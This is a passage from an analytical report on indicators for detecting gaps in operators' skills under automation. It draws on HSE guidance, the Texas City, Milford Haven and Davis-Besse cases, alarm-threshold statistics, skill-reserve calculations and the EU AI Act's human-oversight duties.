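Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already published a method for choosing such measures, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006). It grew out of work with the chemical industry that followed an investigation at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland. A company first lists the major accidents it could have and the controls meant to prevent them. For each control, it defines success, then chooses a lagging indicator that counts failures to achieve it and one or two leading indicators that check the activities success depends on.

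The guide's worked example is an imaginary storage site with 160 tanks, where staff transfer chemicals from ships to tanks and from tanks to lorries. Three of its pairs concern human competence or the equipment operators rely on.

| Control | Lagging indicator | Leading indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Staff competence | Transfers that go wrong because staff lacked the necessary knowledge or experience | Share of transfer staff with the required competence |
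| Operating procedures | Transfers that go wrong because a procedure was incorrect or unclear | Share of procedures reviewed on time |
| Instruments and alarms | Safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail, in use or in testing | Shares of tests and of repairs completed on schedule |

Managers then set a tolerance for each leading indicator, the point at which they will step in. HSE wants the management team to set it, not the person who does the work. This is sensible because that person has an interest in a lenient limit.

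The leading and lagging indicators of competence are only as good as the company's definition of competence. HSE lets the company decide what training and experience its staff need, so the leading indicator could be a count of certificates. The lagging indicator depends on an investigator's judgment of whether each failed transfer was caused by ignorance, a bad procedure or poor communication. If the investigator tends to blame procedures, the indicator will make staff look more competent than they are.

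HSE also advises companies that if the leading indicators look good but the lagging one looks bad, the control probably doesn't work. In the opposite case, it says, the company is probably measuring something too remote from the control that matters.

The second rule is dangerous for skills that people rarely use. Suppose 60% of a plant's operators fail a test of shutting it down by hand, but the plant has recorded no failed manual shutdowns. Under HSE's rule, the managers should suspect the test. But if nobody has had to shut the plant down by hand, the clean record is no evidence of skill. Even five successful shutdowns in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. A company that applies the method to takeovers therefore has to log how often people have to take over, as well as how often they fail.

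### Hopkins's objection to the labels

Hopkins admires the HSE guide but shows that it uses "leading" and "lagging" in three incompatible ways. He sorts the guide's indicators into three types and compares its formal definition of the terms with its examples and its statement that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging indicators measure outcomes.

| Type of indicator | Formal definition | Most of the examples | Inputs and outcomes |
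|---|---|---|---|
| Safety activity, such as alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Failures found by checking, such as alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use, such as alarms that fail when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

This confusion can lead companies to collect the wrong data. A manager told to find more leading indicators may report that staff tested 98% of the alarms on time but omit that a fifth of those alarms failed. The equivalent measures for a competence gap would be the share of drills held on schedule, the share of crews who failed them, and the share of real takeovers that went wrong.

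Hopkins cares more about whether events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If they do, failures during actual operation are the best measure, because each one has already brought the plant closer to an accident. If they don't, a company should count earlier, more frequent events, going back only as far as it needs to get a meaningful rate. By that reasoning, a plant whose operators take over every week should count failed takeovers, while one whose operators take over once in five years has to rely on tests.

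He also warns against paying people for safety activity. A manager who needs to train more staff can shorten the course in good conscience, whereas hiding equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

### Alarm load

In the process industry, alarm load is the most direct sign that a control system gives operators more work than they can handle. Engineers count the alarms logged at one operator's console in each ten-minute period, separating normal running from the minutes after an upset. Under a widely used guide from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running is very likely acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, while more than 100 is excessive.

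The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. After a lightning storm upset the plant, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it and broke out of the flare system, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. If they shared the alarms equally, each had about 125 in ten minutes. An operator who needed 30 seconds to deal with each alarm could have handled 20 in that time.

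An alarm count measures the demand on operators, which is only half of the competence gap. If the count stays at five an hour while operators forget what the alarms mean, the gap widens but the indicator doesn't change. The count can also fall for bad reasons, such as staff switching off alarms that annoy them. Texas City's problem was nearly the opposite of Milford Haven's. An alarm that should have sounded did not, so a low alarm rate there would have been falsely reassuring.

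Alarm floods follow many large upsets, and plants often shut down safely during one. To measure how much a flood harms performance, a company could simulate a stuck valve with ten alarms for some crews and 100 for others, then compare how many crews in each group find the fault. That would at least show whether the limit on alarms suits its own operators.

### Scoring the safeguards at Texas City

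Schmitz tried to combine the state of several safeguards into one indicator. Safety engineers often assume that a good safeguard cuts the risk of an accident by a factor of ten, so six independent ones cut it by a factor of a million. His indicator compares the actual reduction with the designed one on a logarithmic scale:

indicator = log₁₀(actual risk reduction) ÷ log₁₀(designed risk reduction)

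He counted six safeguards against overfilling at Texas City: the level control, the start-up procedure and four alarms. He judged that on the day of the accident they could reduce the risk by a factor of only 100 to 1,000, which gives a score of 33–50%. To the operator, all six appeared to be working, which gives a score of 100%.

Because the score is logarithmic, it makes the loss of protection look smaller than it was. The 50% score means that risk was reduced by a factor of 1,000 instead of a million, which is a thousandth of the protection, not half. A manager's screen that shows this indicator should also show the risk reduction.

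Schmitz also points out that the four alarms were not fully independent, because all of them relied on the same operator. A gap in that operator's competence can therefore defeat all four. Suppose an operator who understands the plant fails to respond correctly to each alarm one time in ten, independently. All four responses then fail once in 10,000 times. If 5% of operators don't understand the plant well enough to respond correctly to any of the alarms, the figure rises to about one in 20, and adding a fifth alarm would barely change it.

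Schmitz concludes that monitoring of this kind could have predicted the accident. The evidence is weak, because he assigned the scores with access to the investigation reports. A manager in early 2005 would first have had to discover that the gauge misled people and that an alarm did not work. Schmitz leaves a test on future accidents to later research.

In a companion study, *Predicting major hazard accidents in the process industry based on organizational factors*, Schmitz, Reniers and colleagues (2021) grouped the management behind the safeguards into nine factors, including training and competence. They also examined a near-accident at OCI Nitrogen in 2018, when an operator on a round smelled ammonia and the plant shut down. A pipe with a 50 mm thick wall had cracked along a weld because in 2012 workers had forced the pipe into line before welding it, and the inspector had not been there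 to stop them.

The researchers list audit questions that might have exposed the problem, such as how supervisors check that welders follow the procedure, how the company tests knowledge, and whether it trains people for unusual situations. But nobody at the plant had known that hydrogen could crack this pipework, so an ordinary test of staff knowledge would have missed the gap because the examiners didn't know either. The study only explains this one event after the fact and doesn't predict accidents. Schmitz and colleagues also haven't settled how bad an audit result must be before managers should act.

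### A survey followed by a year of incidents

One study surveyed employees about safety and then counted the incidents that followed. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) used a 2007 survey of a large manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. In the survey, 7,728 employees at 62 sites rated 12 statements about safety, such as whether the site did a good job of routine housekeeping. The study matched their answers with each site's incidents in the year before the survey and the year after.

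The incidents were environmental releases, fires or explosions, and property damage, each at four levels of severity starting with "learning events". The company also had a more serious level, which included property damage above $150,000, but those incidents were too rare to analyse. The study therefore can't show whether the survey predicts major accidents.

Sites with better housekeeping ratings had fewer minor fires and explosions the following year (correlation −0.44, 95% confidence interval about −0.21 to −0.62). Housekeeping ratings also predicted two levels of environmental release, and sites where employees said problems were promptly corrected had fewer incidents of two kinds.

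Those five results come from 144 forward-looking correlations, about seven of which would reach significance by chance if none of the relationships were real. The result for housekeeping and fires is still strong enough to take seriously, but the other four could easily be noise. With 62 sites, the study had only an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.35, so it could also have missed weaker ones.

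Housekeeping ratings were related to minor fires in the year before the survey almost as strongly (−0.40) as to those in the year after. Payne and colleagues take such results as evidence that safety climate is both a leading and a lagging indicator. A simpler explanation is that some sites are persistently untidy and persistently have more fires. The ratings would then help a company decide which sites to inspect, but they would give early warning only if a site's ratings dropped before its fires increased, which these results don't show.

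### What the reviews found

Reviewers have mostly been disappointed by the research on process safety indicators. Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues (2016), in *Process safety indicators, a review of literature*, found no "silver bullet" and questioned both the split into leading and lagging indicators and the habit of turning safety into numbers. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, still found little published empirical research. Leading and lagging indicators should be related if they measure earlier and later stages of the same accidents, but nobody had demonstrated that they were. They also doubted that a measure such as the number of safety meetings gives any information about how a particular plant could explode.

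A review for Norway's petroleum regulator, covering 174 documents from 2009 onwards, reached a similar conclusion. According to JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, the reviewers found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of major accidents, and no proof that using indicators has an effect. This lack of evidence does not show that indicators fail, and it is unsurprising because major accidents are so rare.

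The most favourable figures come from a review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (2024). Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues found 48 studies published since 2010 and judged that 27 contained evidence of a favourable link between leading indicators and later safety. The effect was unclear in 20 others, and one found no effect.

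The apparent majority in favour is weak evidence, because all 48 studies were observational and the reviewers rated only seven at low risk of bias. Fifteen evaluated a new guideline, tool or process. All 15 reported improvement, but only three reported whether it was statistically significant. These 15 also don't test prediction, since a new tool can make a workplace safer without giving anyone a warning. Companies may also be less willing to publish a failed scheme.

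The studies mostly measured everyday outcomes. Twenty-five counted injuries, 18 counted accidents, 14 counted incidents and five counted deaths, and some counted several of these. Construction was the most common industry. A measure that predicts falls from scaffolding may be useful, but Texas City is a reason not to assume that it also predicts explosions.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a standard set of performance indicators for every commercial reactor since 2000. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Each indicator has colour bands, from green for normal performance to red, and a worse colour brings more inspection.

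A separate programme, begun after the 1970s debates over reactor risk, studies precursors. Analysts take a real event, such as a failed pump, and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that it would have damaged the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. Weighting events by this chance avoids a problem with incident counts in aviation, which treat a trivial fault and a near-disaster as equal.

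The model uses an estimate of how often operators fail to respond correctly. If their skill declined and the analysts kept the old estimate, the calculated risk would stay the same. A precursor programme can therefore reveal a competence gap only if someone regularly checks the model's assumptions about operators.

Damage found at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2002 exposed a weakness in the wider system. Boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator had considered the plant a good performer. It later classed the damage as a significant precursor, meaning a chance of core damage of at least one in a thousand, but it could begin that analysis only after workers had found the hole.

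### Measures of competence that anyone has tested

Most of this research is about how companies manage safety, and very little of it measures what operators can do. None of the 12 statements in the survey by Payne's team was about skill. The closest, taken from the survey of BP's refineries after Texas City, was about whether operators had the authority to act, including by shutting down, when a safety device failed. It was essentially useless for predicting the next year's incidents, with correlations ranging from −0.06 to 0.13.

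The researchers suggest that authority to act was too common across the company to distinguish one site from another. Their figures don't fit that explanation well, because ratings of that authority varied more between sites than ratings of housekeeping did. A more important reason may be that the outcomes were mostly minor. Authority to shut down a plant should matter most in the rare emergencies that the study had to leave out, and an operator can have that authority without knowing when to use it.

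Training records are usually used in place of a measure of skill. The Lloyd's Register Foundation review includes training in its definition of a leading indicator, but none of its five categories of studies is for tests of what people can do unaided. Some of the 25 studies that mixed several indicators may include a count of training, but its separate contribution would be hard to isolate.

The American nuclear indicators include a better one, which measures actual performance against a limit fixed beforehand. Plants report how often staff in drills and real events classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action both correctly and on time. A plant whose success rate falls below 90% loses its green rating. Other industries could copy this indicator, but it covers only decisions about warning and protecting the public, so a crew could score 100% and still be unable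 to bring the reactor back under control by hand.

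## Setting alarm levels and deciding what to do when an indicator moves

Regulators rarely set alarm levels like the 90% limit for emergency drills at American nuclear plants, so most organisations have to choose their own. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer sites in trouble but also flags more sites that are fine. Because serious trouble is rare, false alarms will usually outnumber real ones.

### What a flag is worth

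Suppose a company has 100 sites, and staff at two of them have lost so much skill that those sites are heading for a serious failure. The company's indicator catches 80% of such sites and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it flags 1.6 of the two troubled sites and 9.8 of the 98 sound ones, so only about 14% of the flagged sites are in trouble.

The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance of trouble from 2% to 14%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.5%. But the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common trouble is. It would be 47% if ten of the 100 sites were in trouble, and about 4% if only one site in 200 were. A company seldom knows this base rate, so it should repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

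The error rates are also hard to estimate. Boettiger and Hastings point out that researchers have mainly tested warning signals on systems already known to be approaching a collapse, and so have largely overlooked false alarms. To estimate its false-alarm rate, the company needs results from many healthy sites. It will have too few serious failures to measure the detection rate directly, but it can thoroughly test unaided performance at a sample of sites and check how many of the sites that fail had already set off the indicator. This shows whether the indicator detects competence gaps, but not whether it predicts accidents.

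### Choosing the level

The table shows what happens when the company moves the alarm level on one indicator, assuming that scores at sound and troubled sites form bell curves of equal width. The last two columns give a weighted total of all errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed site as either 10 or 100.

| Sound sites wrongly flagged | Troubled sites caught | False alarms | Missed sites | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
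|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 1.0 | 1.16 | 12.6 | 117 |
| 5% | 68% | 4.9 | 0.63 | 11.2 | 68 |
| 10% | 80% | 9.8 | 0.40 | 13.8 | 50 |
| 20% | 90% | 19.6 | 0.20 | 21.6 | 40 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company does best with the setting that flags 5% of sound sites. If a miss is 100 times as bad, even the most sensitive setting in the table is worthwhile, although more than 90% of its flags are wrong.

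The harm attributed to a missed warning should include only what the warning would have prevented. If retraining prevents failure at half the troubled sites, a missed warning does half as much harm on average as a failure, which weakens the case for a sensitive alarm. The harm from a false alarm should include lost attention as well as money, since managers who have investigated nine sound sites in a row may not examine the tenth carefully.

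The best alarm level also depends on how the company responds to a flag. When 14% of flagged sites are in trouble, responding to every flag is worthwhile only if each response at a troubled site prevents harm worth more than about seven times the response's cost. An extra unaided test could easily meet that standard, but closing a site for a month might not. It therefore makes sense to set several alarm levels and reserve the more expensive responses for stronger evidence.

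### Combining indicators

A company can cut false alarms by acting only when two indicators agree. In this table, each indicator on its own has the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Troubled sites caught | Sound sites flagged | Flagged sites that are in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 64% | 1% | 57% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 96% | 19% | 9% |
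| Both must flag, errors correlated at 0.5 | 72% | 5.5% | 21% |

Requiring both indicators to raise an alarm increases the share of flags that are correct to about 57%, but misses more than a third of the troubled sites. The 57% figure holds only if, among sound sites, a false alarm from one indicator doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If the two indicators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share is only 21%.

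Real indicators rarely meet that assumption because they share causes. A short-staffed site may cancel drills and submit few incident reports, so both counts look bad even if its operators are skilled. A site with a diligent administrator may look good on both while its operators forget how to run the plant by hand. Gan and Gan give an example from automated checking, in which a human reviewer and a second AI model rely on the same incorrect reference material. Removing the usual checker would not reveal the error.

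The company can use the cheaper indicator at all 100 sites and give an unaided test only at the sites it flags. This takes about 11 tests instead of 100 and gives the same result as running both indicators everywhere and requiring both to flag a site.

Dashboards often use the opposite rule. HSE suggests that a site-level indicator could turn red if any plant on the site is red, and a company-level one if any site is red. If a site has ten plants, each with an independent 10% chance of a false red, the site will show red 65% of the time when nothing is wrong. HSE also offers the option of giving more weight to the most important controls, which would reduce this problem.

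Averaging has a different weakness, because three good scores can offset a terrible one. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) addresses this by combining an average with a limit on each score. Its protocol, from a research lab at the bank Santander, helps a company decide which jobs to automate. It scores each job from 0 to 1 on four risks, including the loss of unwritten knowledge and of the ability to recover when the automation fails. A score of 0.70 or more on any risk rules out full automation. A job that passes all four must also have a weighted average below 0.60, so one that scores 0.65 on everything still needs human supervision. The lab chose the weights by internal consensus and tried the protocol on stylised job profiles. The structure is worth copying, but there is no evidence that 0.60 and 0.70 are the right thresholds for a bank or a control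 room.

### A warning has to arrive before retraining can help

Suppose a plant tests its operators every three months, then takes a month to mark the results, another month to repeat the test, and six months to retrain people. A decline that begins just after a test could go on for 11 months before retraining takes effect. If the alarm is set at the lowest acceptable level of skill, the operators will be below that level for most of that time.

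Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve to cover such a delay. In their example, a task requires a capability of 1, people lose 10% of their capability each period, and training that starts when the automation fails first counts four periods later. The organisation must get through the failure and the next three periods with the skill it already has. If it starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To end that stretch at 1, it has to start with

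1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting stock is the requirement divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of capability that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

The same calculation gives an alarm level for a slow decline. Retraining takes effect just in time if it starts as soon as capability drops to 1.372. Each period spent confirming the alarm raises the necessary level by a ninth, so with one period of confirmation the alarm level must be 1.524.

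Suppose Gan and Gan's imaginary organisation wants its staff to still catch 90% of errors three periods after the checker fails, while wrongly flagging 5% of correct cases. If capability is measured as d′ squared, they would have to catch about 96% at the start, so the alarm should go off below 96%, not 90%. But in a test with 100 faulty cases, a team whose true rate is 96% will score below that more than a third of the time. The organisation would need longer tests or would have to accept many alarms about teams that are good enough.

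The 10% loss and the four-period delay are illustrations. At a loss of 20% per period, the starting stock would be 1.95. The reserve can be smaller if training already under way will produce skilled people in time, if working by hand during the outage maintains skills, or if the outage is short. At a 10% loss, an outage of two periods requires a stock of 1.11. An organisation can estimate the delay from how long past trainees took to become competent, which errs on the safe side because people may be useful before they are fully trained.

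A reserve of human skill is most expensive where the automation is best, because an organisation with good automation would otherwise keep little skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, guaranteeing that staff can catch at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker fails adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, but about 15% with the strongest. These costs include the harm from missed errors.

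### Alternatives to a reserve

An organisation may need little or no reserve if it has another way to stay safe when the automation fails. Gan and Gan list several alternatives, each of which depends on a condition the organisation can check beforehand.

| Alternative | What it depends on | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict or suspend operations | A safe way to stop | An aircraft already in flight |
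| Slow down decisions | Harm that doesn't grow while people wait | A reactor upset |
| Use a second check | Evidence that doesn't share the first check's errors | Two checkers with the same faulty reference |
| Bring in outside experts | Arrival before the next important decision | A software fault that hits every customer at once |
| Accept more false alarms | Time to deal with the extra cases | A ward that is already full |

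Gan and Gan quantify the last of these. If staff may wrongly flag 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, the expertise they need to catch 90% of errors falls by about half, from 8.31 to 4.26 in squared d′ units. At the higher rate, the organisation whose skills had declined most in their simulation would catch 50.6% of errors when its checker failed, instead of 21.5%. But if it handles 1,000 sound cases a day, it would hold back 200 of them instead of 50.

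Organizations can easily overestimate the backups they write into their plans, so they should test them. A hospital that counts on calling in retired nurses should phone some of them on an ordinary day to find out how many could come and how many know the current drug charts. A plant whose backup is to shut down should check that its operators can do so without the automation that has failed.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

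If most alarms are false, a manager who explains one away will usually be right, which makes it easy to explain away a real one too. An organisation can avoid debating each alarm by deciding beforehand what response each level of evidence requires and who must act. The table is only an example.

| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator crosses its level | Extra unaided test on fresh cases within a month | Safety manager |
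| The test confirms a shortfall | Supervised practice, and a second person to check the riskiest decisions | Head of training |
| A retest fails, or a real takeover goes badly | Use of the automation only for tasks that staff could take over, with a lighter workload | Head of operations |
| Staff fall below the minimum and no alternative covers the gap | Suspension of the operation | Chief executive |

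Limiting the automation can be dangerous if people who have just failed an unaided test must then do the whole job by hand. An airline could instead keep the autopilot but assign the affected crews only to flights in good weather, with an experienced instructor on board. The plan should also state what result will end the restriction. Otherwise, the restriction may drag on or lapse unnoticed.

Each indicator also needs a named owner. HSE advises making one person responsible for collecting the data, reporting it to management and raising the alarm when a result falls outside its limit. HSE also wants managers to follow up every breach, since otherwise there is little point in collecting the data.

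HSE also recommends reviewing the limits, because managers may at first set them too strictly or too leniently. A manager who reviews a limit just after a breach will be tempted to loosen it. Setting the review dates in advance removes most of that temptation.

An approval to automate can also have an expiry date. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues project each risk score up to five years ahead. In one example, a job scores 0.62 for the risk that regulators will later demand human oversight, and the score rises by 0.05 a year. After three years it would be 0.77, which is above the 0.70 limit, so the company may automate the job now but has to reassess it by then. They assumed the yearly increase rather than measuring it. An organisation could use the same method for skills once it had measured how fast its own people lose them.

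### When scores bring rewards or penalties

An indicator becomes less reliable once people stand to gain or lose from its results. Suppose staff at the 100 sites start hiding problems, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 40% while the false alarm rate stays at 10%. The company would then catch, on average, fewer than one of its two troubled sites, and only 7.5% of the sites it flagged would be troubled. Detection could fall further at the sites with the worst problems, because staff there have the most to hide.

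Reports may fall because people stop reporting events, as may have happened in American aviation in 1972, when reported near misses fell as an immunity provision expired. An airline can check for this by comparing pilots' reports with its flight recorder data. If the recorders show a steady 50 serious deviations a year, and pilots used to report 40 of them but now report 15, the drop in reports is not evidence that flying has become safer.

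Crews may also rehearse for drills. Air France 447's co-pilots had done announced stall exercises, which gave false reassurance even though nobody cheated. A bonus for high scores would add a motive to tell the next crew what to expect. An organisation can estimate the effect by giving some crews an announced drill and others a surprise drill of similar difficulty. A widening gap between their scores suggests that crews are learning to pass the drill without learning the skill it is meant to test.

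An organisation can lower its count of failed takeovers by moving some into a milder category, such as "training observation". The injury rate used for bonuses at Texas City similarly left out deaths. The organisation should keep the original descriptions and have an outsider classify a random sample without seeing the official category. If the official count of failed takeovers halves while the outsider's count stays the same, the drop comes from reclassification rather than improved safety.

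The simplest protection is to keep pay independent of the indicator, but an alarm level with no consequences achieves nothing. A workable compromise is to discipline people for concealing results but not for getting bad ones. A site that reports a failed drill would get instructors and time to practise. Managers may still see extra training as a punishment if it takes their staff off the job, so the organisation should pay for replacements.

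### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places duties on suppliers of high-risk AI systems and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the suppliers' duty to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If both people look at the same blurred image, their checks will be far from independent.

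Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Even then, a supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, as warning that a hiring system could remain outside the law indefinitely in this way.

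The Act handles aviation and machinery through those sectors' own rules. When the Commission writes aviation rules, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account without interfering with the existing aviation authorities. It must also add requirements to the machinery regulation to provide a consistent level of protection, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act does not say how to measure whether overseers are competent, or how often. Gan and Gan note that it also doesn't specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage when the AI is unavailable. American reactor operators, by comparison, must take an operating test every year. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume this is enough.

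The duty on automation bias has a similar weakness. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of it. A reviewer who understands automation bias may still approve 300 cases an hour because her employer expects it. The 2026 regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations need only take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

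Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on suppliers' quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A deployer can already collect better evidence than a chart by keeping dated results of each overseer's unaided tests and a record of the required detection and false-alarm rates it set before each test.
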